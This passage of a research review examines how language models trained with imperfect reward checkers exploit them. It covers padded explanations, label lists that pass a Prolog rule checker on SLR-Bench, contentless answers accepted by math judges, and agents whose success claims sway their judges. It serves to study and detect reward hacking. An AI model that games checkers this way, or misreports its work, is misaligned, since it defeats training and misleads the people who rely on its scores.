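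Because the researchers wrote padded texts themselves, the audit can detect a weakness to padding before any model has learned to pad. But it can only reveal weaknesses that its designers thought to include, and the signed gap depends on the mix of texts. The language model that identified citations scored the templates slightly too low, but it scored the explanations that the model wrote before reinforcement learning clearly too high, giving them 0.884 when the exact score was 0.731.

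### What the trained models cited

The researchers took Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model already trained on example explanations, and trained it further with a method similar to GRPO, using eight explanations per prompt. They also scored every output with the exact reward, but used this score for training only in the control runs. After 150 steps, they tested the models on 96 requests under four sets of rules not used in training.

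True quality in the table is the exact score on this test, which was 0.731 before reinforcement learning. The last column gives the average number of features cited in the first and last 20 training steps. Where there are two values, they come from two runs.

| Training reward | Selection error | Signed gap | True quality | Features cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
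| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Noise, 5 percent | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | 4.7 → 3.8 |
| Noise, 15 percent | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Noise, 30 percent | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | 5.1 → 4.5 |
| Language model finds citations | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

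In the first sufficiency run, the model's score under its own reward reached 0.940 on the test while its true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The recall-only model scored 0.974 under its own reward and 0.692 under the exact measure. Only these two rewards greatly increased the number of features cited.

One explanation from the end of the sufficiency training mentions the user's role, the missing authentication, the access level, the tool, the personal data, the credentials, the domain and the earlier violations. All eight features are true of the request, but only three matter, so precision is 0.375 and the exact score is 0.55. The sufficiency reward was still 1. Despite the padding, the average length fell from 65 to 57 words in one sufficiency run and from 68 to 58 in the other. All the rewards included a penalty for excessive length, but the model still fit more features into fewer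 words.

Arunkumar and colleagues measure the damage to a model by subtracting its true quality from the average true quality of the two models trained on the exact reward. For the sufficiency reward, damage averages 0.218. Training on the exact reward raised quality by 0.140, so about two thirds of the damage is improvement that the model missed. The rest is decline from the starting point.

The comparison between the exact and recall-only rewards comes closest to isolating the cause. Both use the same maximum over minimal reasons, but only the exact reward penalizes irrelevant features. With the penalty, the model learned to cite fewer features and its explanations improved, whereas without it the model cited more and its explanations got worse. The missing penalty therefore caused the damage, and the maximum did no visible harm. The exact score can't fully prove that the maximum is harmless,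 because true quality is defined with the same maximum and so wouldn't reflect some of its faults. The drop in citations to just under four is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that definition. The finding also applies only to a maximum over reasons that are all correct, so it doesn't show that a grader can safely pick the best of several incompatible readings.

### Rewards that failed without padding

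The outcome-only reward gave the model almost nothing to learn from. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight outputs in a group usually earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. True quality ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of its starting value.

Random noise lowered quality without encouraging padding. With a 15 percent error rate per feature, the grader misreads at least one citation in about 80 percent of explanations. It sometimes rewards an irrelevant feature, but not consistently enough to teach the model to cite everything.

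The run with Claude Haiku ended at 0.865, about the same as the exact-reward average of 0.871. Arunkumar and colleagues call this verifier an LLM judge, but it only listed the cited features, and the program then applied the exact formula, including precision. A fairly accurate reader therefore did no measurable harm in this run, but the result is little evidence about a judge that gives an overall grade. In another harmless case, the verifier's copy of the rules lacked one rule. Its scores were far too low, but it still ranked explanations nearly correctly, and this kind of training depends mostly on the ranking.

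The researchers fitted a simple formula to the damage in the 13 runs with degraded rewards:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \times s \times u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ the share of steps that produced an update. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic rewards and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run this gives $1.81 \times 0.209 \times 0.547 = 0.21$, close to the observed 0.20. For the outcome-only run it gives 0.07, less than half of the observed 0.16. The fit is also retrospective, because the selection errors in the table come from a second audit, on the training rules, which the researchers carried out after these runs.

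Their advice to prefer pessimistic rewards should be applied with some care. The recall-only reward and the reward with 15 percent noise have almost the same selection error, and noise did slightly more damage in these runs (0.19 and 0.22, against 0.18 for recall only). The optimistic reward looks worse only after adjusting for the half of its steps that produced no update. The sign of the gap was more informative about the kind of damage than about the amount. Optimism led to padding because the model could easily produce the overrated outputs. Gupta and Joshi likewise find that the harm from a false positive depends on whether the policy can reach it.

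### A smaller effect in replication

Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program for different hardware and compared the sufficiency and exact rewards ten more times, using Qwen3-4B and another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency reward did damage in all ten comparisons, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. It also always led the model to cite more features than its control. But the damage was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally.

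The paper tested several explanations for the difference, including the number of trainable weights, the numerical precision and the amount of training, and none accounted for it. It concludes that a model has to be competent enough before padding does damage, because giving Phi-3.5-mini more example explanations beforehand raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087. That increase is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it may be due to chance.

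The recall-only reward did the most damage in the replication, at 0.122. The damage from 15 percent noise was clearly smaller, at 0.018 and 0.012 in two runs. This supports the claim that a missing precision term is a more serious fault than noise, although the recall-only result is again from a single run. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and all the measurable damage comes from one family of artificial access rules.

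### When F1 hides the padding

The researchers also tested six versions of Qwen3-4B on five published sets of access rules, with 80 requests in total. The model trained on sufficiency still cited nearly everything. Its recall was 0.965, and its precision was 0.702, about the same as the lowest precision among the other five. Its F1 of 0.779 was the highest of the six. The two models trained on the exact reward scored 0.740 and 0.745, and the model without extra training scored 0.728. These differences are within the margin of error, but a reader who saw only the F1 scores would have no reason to suspect padding.

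Padding lowers the score little when there are few features to add, and two of the five rule sets have only three features. If the reason consists of two of those three, citing all three scores 0.80, while citing only one of the correct two scores 0.67. So the same formula that gave 0.46 to a list of all ten features can give a higher score for citing everything than for citing too little when there are fewer features. Reporting precision and recall separately makes the padding visible.

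### How much an extra has to cost

Adding a precision term is the remedy that Arunkumar and colleagues recommend, but it has to be large enough. In the companion paper, they trained a similar model to find minimal reasons without seeing the rules, by sending test queries to a program. Their first reward was a weighted sum that included precision:

$$0.25\,R + 0.15\,P + 0.25\,[\text{sufficient}] + 0.20\,[\text{exactly minimal}] + \dots,$$

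where each bracket is 1 if the answer has that property and 0 otherwise. Within 25 steps the average reward had risen by 0.012, but the share of exactly minimal answers had fallen from 58 to 33 percent of 24 test requests. The number of surplus features had risen from 0.5 to 2.0 per answer.

Padding could still raise a model's average score because of the weights. Suppose a model knows that two features belong to the only minimal reason but is unsure about a third. If the third is needed, leaving it out lowers the score by 0.53, because the answer is then neither sufficient nor minimal. If it isn't needed, including it lowers the score by only 0.25. The model therefore scores higher on average by including any feature with more than a 32 percent chance of being needed. Under recall only, any chance above zero is enough. Under F1, the threshold is 50 percent, since either mistake lowers the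 score by 0.20.

The researchers then removed much of the incentive to pad by raising the weight for an exactly minimal answer to 0.50 and subtracting 0.05 for each surplus feature, which put the threshold at 49 percent. In one run, the surplus on new requests fell from 1.17 to 0.75 features, but the share of exact answers barely changed, from 53 to 56 percent. In a second run, the model lost the ability to do the task, and its reward fell too.

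The precision term had a much larger effect in a study of chemistry questions. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to call programs that look up or calculate chemical properties. When the reward was recall over the calls in a reference solution, the model made 18.33 calls per question, when an average of 3.15 were needed. About half were repeats, and in 97 percent of cases the model used up its budget without answering. In three variants with F1 as the reward, it made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question and always finished. Each question had only one reference solution, so the model made excess calls even though the grader wasn't taking the highest score over several alternatives.

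A reward can also give precision too much weight. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained models to write long factual answers and found that rewarding only the share of correct claims made the answers much shorter and less detailed, since a single safe fact gets a perfect score. They therefore added a reward for the number of correct claims, but that allowed a different kind of padding. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment said he was an immigration attorney and continued with many correct facts about immigration law. The precision term did not penalize these facts because they were true, just as the irrelevant features in the access explanations were true of the request. The final reward added a term for which a language model compared each answer's quality and relevance with those of an answer from the original model.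 With all three terms, the share of false claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average and the answers contained 23 percent more correct facts.

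## A logic checker that accepts a list of cases as a rule

A precision term doesn't penalize an output whose statements are all correct but don't answer the question. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports such outputs in a test of inductive reasoning, where a model sees labeled examples and has to infer the rule behind the labels. The grading program checks only whether the answer gives every example the right label, so a list of the labels passes with perfect precision and recall even though it contains no rule.

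### A task with four trains

The tasks come from SLR-Bench, which Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. Each task describes several trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. A program creates each task by choosing a hidden rule, then generating random trains and labeling them by that rule until it has equal numbers of eastbound and westbound trains. The model has to find a rule that separates the two groups and write it in Prolog, a programming language for logic.

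The example below has four trains with one car each. The names and colors come from test code that Lukas Helff published as lukashelff, and the loads are new.

| Train | Car | Color | Load | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `train0` | `car0_1` | red | barrel | eastbound |
| `train1` | `car1_1` | blue | vase | westbound |
| `train2` | `car2_1` | red | diamond | eastbound |
| `train3` | `car3_1` | blue | pot | westbound |

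Suppose the hidden rule is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. In Prolog this is `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).` Here `:-` means "if", the comma between the two conditions means "and", and T and C can stand for any train and any car. The list of eastbound trains is `eastbound(train0). eastbound(train2).` It doesn't need to mention the westbound trains, because Prolog treats as false anything it can't prove. For the same reason, it would label a fifth train westbound even if it had a red car.

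To grade an answer $H$, the checker adds it to the known facts $B$ about the trains. It then tests whether every eastbound label follows and no westbound train comes out as eastbound:

$$B \cup H \models e \text{ for all } e \in E^+, \qquad B \cup H \not\models e \text{ for all } e \in E^-,$$

where $E^+$ contains the statement "this train is eastbound" for each eastbound train, and $E^-$ the same statement for each westbound one. Helff and colleagues call this extensional verification. The checker doesn't compare the answer's text with the hidden rule, because programmers can write one rule in many ways and several rules may fit the same trains.

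### Renaming the objects

Isomorphic perturbation testing distinguishes rules from lists by checking the same answer twice. The first check is the ordinary one. Before the second, a program gives each train and car its own new name but keeps colors, loads and other properties the same. In the example, `train0` becomes `t1` and its car, still red, becomes `c1`. The program then checks the unchanged answer against the renamed trains. If the answer passes the first check but fails the second, Helff and colleagues count it as a shortcut.

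After the trains are renamed, the rule about red cars still works. The list refers to `train0` and `train2`, names that no longer exist, so it labels every train westbound and fails. The test needs only the final answer, so outsiders can apply it to models whose weights and reasoning are secret. *ALBI* (2026), which describes a system for learning logical rules, instead renames relations such as "has car" and tests whether the system can still find a correct rule, so it evaluates the system rather than a single answer.

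| Answer | Ordinary check | After renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Eastbound if it has a red car | pass | pass |
| `train0` and `train2` are eastbound | pass | fail |
| Eastbound if it has `car0_1` or `car2_1` | pass | fail |
| Eastbound if it is not westbound | pass | fail |
| Eastbound if it carries a barrel or a diamond | pass | pass |
| Eastbound if it has a blue car | fail | fail |

The third answer is a list of cases written as a rule. GPT-5 gave a similar answer in the benchmark, naming a car from each eastbound train. The fourth answer comes from the test code. It names no object, so renaming objects alone wouldn't expose it. It fails because the second check doesn't define "westbound", so every train counts as "not westbound".

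Isomorphic verification accepts the fifth answer even though it identifies each eastbound train by its load instead of its name, and would label a new train with a red car and a vase westbound. The test checks whether an answer depends on names, not whether it generalizes. A developer could detect such answers by testing them on new trains generated from the hidden rule. But a few trains often fit several reasonable rules, so that test would also reject some answers that explain all the evidence the model had.

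### Which models produced shortcuts

Each model attempted 1,000 tasks once each, with 250 tasks in each of four difficulty tiers. Basic tasks have two to six trains, while hard tasks have 24 to 32 trains and hidden rules with four or five conditions. An answer that passes after renaming also passes before it, so adding together a model's real rules and shortcuts gives the score it would have had under the ordinary check.

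| Model | Real rule, hard tasks | Shortcut, hard tasks | Ordinary check, hard tasks | Shortcuts, all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | under 1% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% | 83 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 74% | 77% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (chat) | 14% | 0 | 14% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 | 7% | 0 |
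| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% | 0 |

On hard tasks, the ordinary check would rank GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5 reasoning models, first and GPT-5 third, but isomorphic checking reverses that order.

Shortcuts became much more common as tasks got harder. The paper's results table records 500 shortcuts, 459 of them on medium or hard tasks, although GPT-5 Nano alone accounts for 368 of the total. This pattern is what one would expect if a model's training included a checker like this one. GPT-5 Nano finds a real rule for 99 percent of basic tasks, so listing cases could raise its score there by only one percentage point. On hard tasks, copying the labels from the prompt could raise its score from 3 percent to nearly 100. F1 similarly gives a model more reason to hedge when it is less certain.

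Shortcuts do not increase with reasoning effort as consistently as the paper suggests. GPT-5 Mini produced 0, 32 and 83 shortcuts at low, medium and high effort, and Helff and colleagues conclude that extra computation helps a model find ways around the task. But in a later and larger comparison, AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, the counts are 70, 368 and 325 for GPT-5 Nano and 4, 57 and 11 for the open model GPT-OSS 120B. Between medium and high effort, the share of all tasks that GPT-OSS 120B solved with a real rule also rose from 55 to 67.5 percent, so with more reasoning the model may have replaced some lists with rules.

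The leaderboard also weakens the paper's claim that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR and systematic among them. The researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo-3 7B and 32B, which did go through RLVR, produced no shortcuts. Of the 56 combinations of model and effort on the leaderboard, 30 have no shortcuts, and the seven with more than 13 shortcuts all involve OpenAI models. Gemini 3 Flash, a reasoning model from Google, found a real rule for 54 percent of hard tasks and produced no shortcuts, and neither did the newer GPT-5.4 Mini. On the page for its testing tool, *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, the research group, AIML-TUDA, attributes the behavior only to "some LLMs".

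### Training with each checker

A comparison of finished models can't show what caused the difference, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model. They started from a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3 that had not yet been through RLVR, and trained each copy on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps. The training differed only in the check used for the reward, which was the ordinary check for one copy and the isomorphic check for the other. They scored both copies with both checks throughout training. The maximum reward was 10.

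With the ordinary check as the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept rising while the isomorphic score leveled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. Gupta and Joshi classify this as a plateau, because the model's real performance stopped improving but did not fall. The delay makes sense if the model rarely produced a complete list at first, which left training little to reinforce. In the other run, the two scores stayed almost equal throughout.

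This is strong evidence that the ordinary check can teach a model to list cases, even though it comes from one small model and a single run with each reward. The second run had no gap, which shows that the model didn't learn to produce shortcuts, but not that it learned to find more rules.

The experiment also helps explain the uneven results among finished models. The released OLMo-3 7B, which its developers trained with RLVR on their own mix of tasks, produced no shortcuts, but an earlier version of the same model learned to produce them when the reward accepted lists. The shortcuts may therefore depend on whether any checker in training rewarded them, rather than on RLVR itself. The amount of training may matter too. OLMo-3.1 32B had the same setup as OLMo-3 32B but a longer RLVR stage, and it produced 13 shortcuts while OLMo-3 32B produced none. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites the paper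 as evidence that RLVR amplifies the exploitation of verifier errors, in contrast to studies that found RLVR robust to such errors.

### Is the question at fault?

A list does label every train correctly, so the models may have followed the instructions, and the fault may lie in the wording. The prompt printed in *SLR* partly supports this objection. It requires a rule of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body.` that uses only the relations provided and separates the trains perfectly. A plain list of trains doesn't fit that form, but a rule that lists cars by name does, because "has car" is one of the relations provided.

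The prompt also includes an instruction to give the shortest correct rule, meaning the one with the fewest conditions. On hard tasks, this favors a general rule over a list, because a list has to cover 12 to 16 eastbound trains. On the simplest tasks, which have one eastbound train, it favors naming that train's car. The rule `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0_1).` has one condition, while a rule about red cars needs two, one to find a car and one to check its color.

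Yet the GPT-5 models took no shortcuts on basic tasks, where the wording best justifies them but real rules were easy to find. Under the same instructions, they produced lists mainly when rules were hard to find, which ambiguous wording alone doesn't explain. The sample task in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* is also more explicit, asking for "the key underlying relational pattern in the train attributes", which a list of names doesn't provide.

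The wording matters more for what we can infer about the models from the lists. Helff and colleagues suggest that models write lists in the form of rules because of pressure to conceal the exploitation, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt requires that form. Helff and colleagues also describe shortcuts in larger models as a deliberate fallback, but acknowledge that their test can't show whether a model's reasoning contains an explicit strategy. In *SLR*, the same research group had interpreted answers that named particular objects as a failure to grasp the task, especially in very small models. Those answers all failed the check, so they weren't successful shortcuts, but they show that a model can name objects without exploiting anything.

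The formal definition of the task in *ALBI* includes a set of permitted hypotheses, along with the facts and the examples. A developer could use that set to exclude every rule that names an individual train or car, and state this in the prompt. This would make the question clearer, but it wouldn't change the reward in training. A policy that produced lists would still earn full marks if the checker accepted them, so the developer has to enforce the restriction in the grading as well.

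AIML-TUDA now distributes both checking programs with the dataset, and the one called `validation_program` is the isomorphic version. Developers who use it for training should probably choose the new names at random. The leaderboard's example changes `train0` to `iso_t0`, and if renaming always followed that pattern, a policy could in principle learn to list the new names instead.

Later work has mostly extended the finding instead of disputing it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes looking for such faults before training by generating many test outputs and submitting them directly to the verifier. It tests this on computer programs and structured commands for software tools, where a verifier may, for example, accept printed text as proof that a program works. A short program could run the equivalent test on SLR-Bench by writing the list for every task from its labels and submitting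 it to the checker.

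## Math answer checkers: strict rules against forgiving models

The graders described so far mostly accepted too much, and most of the remedies made them stricter. In mathematics, researchers have also measured the errors that strictness causes. The usual checkers follow hand-written rules and reject many correct answers. Language models that judge whether two answers mean the same thing can accept many of these, but they also accept wrong answers, and training a model with one such checker ended in collapse.

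### How a rule-based checker compares two answers

A rule-based checker first extracts the final answer, usually from a box that the prompt told the model to put around it. It then normalizes the answer and the reference, for example by removing spaces and writing all fractions the same way. Finally, it compares the two as text, as numbers within a small tolerance, or as formulas that a program can simplify.

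A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". A checker that parses formulas accepts it, but still fails when whether two answers match depends on the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of correct answers that rule-based checkers rejected. In the first, the problem was to count the crossing points of the diagonals of a polygon with $n$ sides. The reference was $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four corners, and the model had written the same quantity as $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. In the second, the problem was to find an angle, and the model answered 45° when the reference was $\pi/4$.

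Minor settings also matter. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used math checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same rewritten reference answers, all mathematically identical to the originals. The audit also found that one checker, which tried several comparisons in turn, wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

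### How many correct answers the rules reject

Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labeled each answer as right or wrong, and its labels closely matched two people's labels on a sample of 1,000. A checker's precision is the share of its accepted answers that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts.

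The researchers tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. All three had a precision of at least 99 percent. The simplest checker, which mostly compares text, had an average recall of 86 percent, so it rejected about one correct answer in seven. The two that parse formulas had average recalls of 92 and 93 percent.

Recall also fell as the answering model improved. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers are more difficult to compare. A fixed set of rules may therefore reject a larger share of correct answers as training improves the model. On the hardest of the four training sets, the simplest checker accepted 78 percent of correct answers. On general science questions, the three checkers accepted 35, 47 and 58 percent.

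In a larger audit, *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined only rejected answers. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, then kept the 226,000 answers that followed the required format but were marked wrong by Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models both approved it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5 percent, were correct. A manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

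The 38 percent is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The model wrote about a million answers. If nearly all of them were in the required format, Prime Verifier rejected about a tenth of the correct answers, which is consistent with the recall Huang and colleagues measured.

### What the rejections cost in training

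Xu and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on difficult questions, with eight answers to each. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked all eight answers wrong for 50 percent of the questions, while the language-model graders did so for 35 percent. On the 15 percent that make up the difference, the model had solved the problem at least once, but every answer earned zero, so GRPO gave the model nothing to learn from. These errors mattered because rare successes on hard questions are especially useful in training.

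The fix was TinyV, a small language model that re-examines only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. Using it added 6 percent to the training time. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 51.8 to 54.5 percent for one model and from 57.2 to 60.0 percent for the other.

Most of that gain came from one test of 250 questions, which the researchers chose because their answers are hard to compare. Scores there rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points. On the other three tests, the average gain was 0.2 points for one model and 1.6 for the other, but Prime Verifier graded those tests and gave no credit for correct answers in forms it couldn't recognize. The training questions were ones on which Prime Verifier had made errors, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary mixture of questions.

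Strict rules have another drawback, because developers often leave out questions whose answers the rules can't compare. When Xu and colleagues trained the same two models on 5,000 easily checked questions, the models scored only 53.0 and 55.8 percent on the test with hard-to-compare answers. When trained on the harder-to-check questions, they scored 58.6 and 62.7 percent even with Prime Verifier's errors, and 68.7 and 69.1 percent with TinyV.

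These results strongly support leniency about wording. Accepting equivalent answers also differs in principle from accepting a list of guesses. It is like extending *SQuAD*'s list of accepted references to every correct way of writing the answer, and a checker that recognized exactly those forms wouldn't reward hedging. In practice, the checker can misclassify unfamiliar forms.

### Adding a model to the rules

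Model-based checkers are either generative or discriminative. A generative checker writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, while a discriminative one gives the verdict directly. In the angle example, a generative checker converted degrees to radians and correctly accepted 45°.

Huang and colleagues combined the two methods. In their hybrid checker, the rules examine every answer and the model examines only those the rules reject. If each verdict is 1 or 0, the reward is

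$$R = \max(V_{\text{rules}}, V_{\text{model}}).$$

The hybrid accepts an answer if either part does, so it is itself a lenient grader. Adding a model may reduce the number of correct answers rejected, but it may also add false positives and can't remove any. How much this matters depends on which wrong answers the model accepts.

In the first tests, adding a 1.5-billion-parameter model to the rules raised recall from 93.5 to 96.8 percent and lowered precision from 99.5 to 98.6 percent on answers to questions from DeepscaleR, one of the training sets. Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each checker. The model trained with the rules alone averaged 55.0 percent on six mathematics tests, and the one trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3 percent. Training with the hybrid took about a quarter longer, but training longer with the rules alone didn't close the gap.

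Better checking doesn't always bring such a gain. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model-based checker classified answers far more accurately than a rule-based one, but using it as the training reward improved results by only 0.8 points.

### How lenient are judges?

A model used alone can produce more false positives and more false negatives than a rule-based checker. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, one model-based checker had a false-positive rate of 33.6 percent and a false-negative rate of 16.2 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker had no false positives and a false-negative rate of 10.4 percent.

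An earlier study proposed a single number for the direction of a judge's errors. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, assume that a judge applies the grading criteria correctly with probability $P_c$. Otherwise it ignores whether the answer is right, and says "correct" with probability $P_+$, which they call its leniency bias. Let $a$ be the share of wrong answers it accepts and $b$ the share of correct answers it rejects. Both kinds of error happen only when the judge doesn't apply the criteria, so

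$$a = (1-P_c)\,P_+, \qquad b = (1-P_c)(1-P_+), \qquad P_+ = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

A leniency bias of 0.5 means the two error rates are equal, and a higher value means the judge leans toward accepting. It measures only the balance between the error rates, so an accurate judge and a poor one can have the same leniency bias.

Thakur and colleagues asked nine models 400 trivia questions and compared the judges' verdicts on the answers with human verdicts. The table gives their estimates for three judges and the error rates derived from those estimates. The last three rows come from a more recent test in which models judged AI agents that operate a computer. For those rows and the two MATH-500 checkers, the leniency bias is derived from the error rates.

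| Checker | Task | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | Leniency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0 |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Trivia | 9% | 4% | 0.69 |
| Llama-3 70B | Trivia | 12% | 1% | 0.90 |
| JudgeLM 7B | Trivia | 6% | 26% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | Computer use | 31.0% | 3.2% | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 11.1% | 8.9% | 0.56 |
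| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Computer use | 12.8% | 19.1% | 0.40 |

Most of these judges lean toward accepting answers, but JudgeLM and Claude Haiku 4.5 lean toward rejecting them, so model-based judges aren't inevitably lenient.

The trivia experiment also shows which wrong answers a judge is likely to accept. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98 percent of answers that named the wrong person or thing and 90 percent of those that named too many, but only 34 percent of answers that were not specific enough, such as a list of Tudor monarchs with "Edward" in place of "Edward VI".

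Judges of computer-use agents have a similar weakness. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 recorded attempts at tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers, each labeled by people as a success or a failure. Accepting an unfinished task was every judge's most common error and accounted for two thirds of all errors. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. The collection contained more failures than successes, but that alone would produce a ratio of only 1.3 to one.

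To find the cause, Sun and colleagues changed what the judges could see. A different selection of screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point, but removing the agent's written record of its thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7 percent of the verdicts. The judges therefore relied heavily on the agent's account, and often accepted failed attempts that ended with a claim of success. An agent trained on such verdicts could gain reward by describing its work more favorably, without finishing more of it.

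On 284 especially difficult attempts, 70 percent of which were failures, the best judge was right 69.7 percent of the time, about as often as a judge that rejected everything would have been.

Even a crude grader may be enough to rank finished models. In the trivia experiment, where none of the nine models had trained on the "contains" rule, the rule ranked them almost exactly as people did. It did so even though it missed correct answers that were worded differently and gave one model 51 percent where people gave about 62.

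### A better checker that failed in training

Huang and colleagues expected a more accurate checker to produce a better model. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter checker from their hybrid on about 20,000 examples of its own reasoning, keeping only those whose verdict agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that the rules had rejected, the checker's recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

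They put the fine-tuned checker into the hybrid and trained Qwen2.5-7B again. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o independently graded the model's answers to 1,000 training questions. The training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's score until about step 450, then suddenly rose above it. GPT-4o's score later fell steeply and test accuracy collapsed. Most of the outputs that exploited the checker were a single symbol or a long string of meaningless text.

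These outputs contain no candidate answers, so they are not hedges. It isn't clear why the checker accepted them. Thakur and colleagues found that some judges approved one-word replies unrelated to the question, and suggest that a judge may mistakenly evaluate the reference instead of the answer. If so, the judge credits the output with a correct answer that appears only in the reference.

The same checker failed on two other training sets. On a second collection of mathematics problems, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's score at about step 400, and the model's best test average was 55.5 percent, compared with 58.7 percent for the rules alone. On science questions, the scores diverged after about 200 steps, and the model's best result was 35.9 percent, below the 36.4 percent it scored before training.

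The table compares the five checkers that Huang and colleagues used with DeepscaleR. Precision and recall cover the whole checker, including its rules. The next column gives the share of empty-symbol answers that the model part accepted in a separate test. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, and the last column averages six tests, including AIME. The test results in the first four rows come from each run's best checkpoint, so the table doesn't show the collapse.

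| Checker | Precision | Recall | Empty answers accepted | AIME 2024 | Six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 99.5% | 93.5% | not tested | 15.3 | 55.0 |
| Rules and original model | 98.6% | 96.8% | 23.6% | 20.4 | 57.3 |
| Rules and fine-tuned model | 98.3% | 97.3% | 29.5% | 17.8 | 55.6 |
| Rules and general-verifier | 99.4% | 98.7% | 5.9% | 18.4 | 57.0 |
| Rules and xVerify-3B | 99.2% | 97.7% | 0.2% | 21.7 | not given |

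On ordinary answers, the original and fine-tuned checkers differ by half a point or less in both precision and recall. A developer could not have predicted from these scores alone that one would improve training and the other would ruin it.

With the discriminative checker, xVerify-3B, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score, and the gap didn't grow. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily and was highest in the final steps. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. A generative checker writes out its reasoning first, and irrelevant text in the answer can distort that reasoning, whereas a discriminative checker skips this step. Training only to separate right from wrong answers may also teach a checker to ignore superficial features of the text.

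Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them separately. The checkers also differed in size and training data. Size probably isn't the main reason, because even a version of xVerify with half a billion parameters accepted almost no contentless answers. Training data could be, because Huang and colleagues' checker learned from real attempts by a capable model, which probably included few contentless ones. Not all fine-tuned generative checkers fail, either. The model trained with general-verifier, which is also generative, did better than the one trained with the rules alone on all three training sets.

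The original model accepted nearly a quarter of the empty answers and accepted meaningless text about twice as often as the fine-tuned version, yet the policy didn't exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was too weak to find the errors, and warn that a stronger one might. They report one run for each checker, so chance may also have played a part.

Other judges have the same fault. Several well-known models in Gupta and Joshi's survey often approve answers with no content, and larger judges are not reliably safer. In some experiments, training with such a judge collapsed, and nearly all the policy's outputs had no content.

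### Why an audit can miss these errors

Suppose one wrong answer in a thousand has no content, and a checker accepts 30 percent of those answers and 2 percent of other wrong answers. The false-positive rate in an audit would be about 2 percent, because answers with no content are too rare to change the average much.

Training changes how common each kind of wrong answer is. If a policy solves a question with probability $p$ and its wrong answers are ordinary ones, the average reward for an honest attempt is $p + 0.02(1-p)$. The average reward for a contentless answer is 0.30, which is higher whenever $p$ is below about 0.29, so the policy gets more reward on hard questions by not attempting them. As contentless answers become more common, the checker's false-positive rate rises toward 30 percent, although the checker hasn't changed. The rate can go higher if the policy settles on the output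 that the checker accepts most often.

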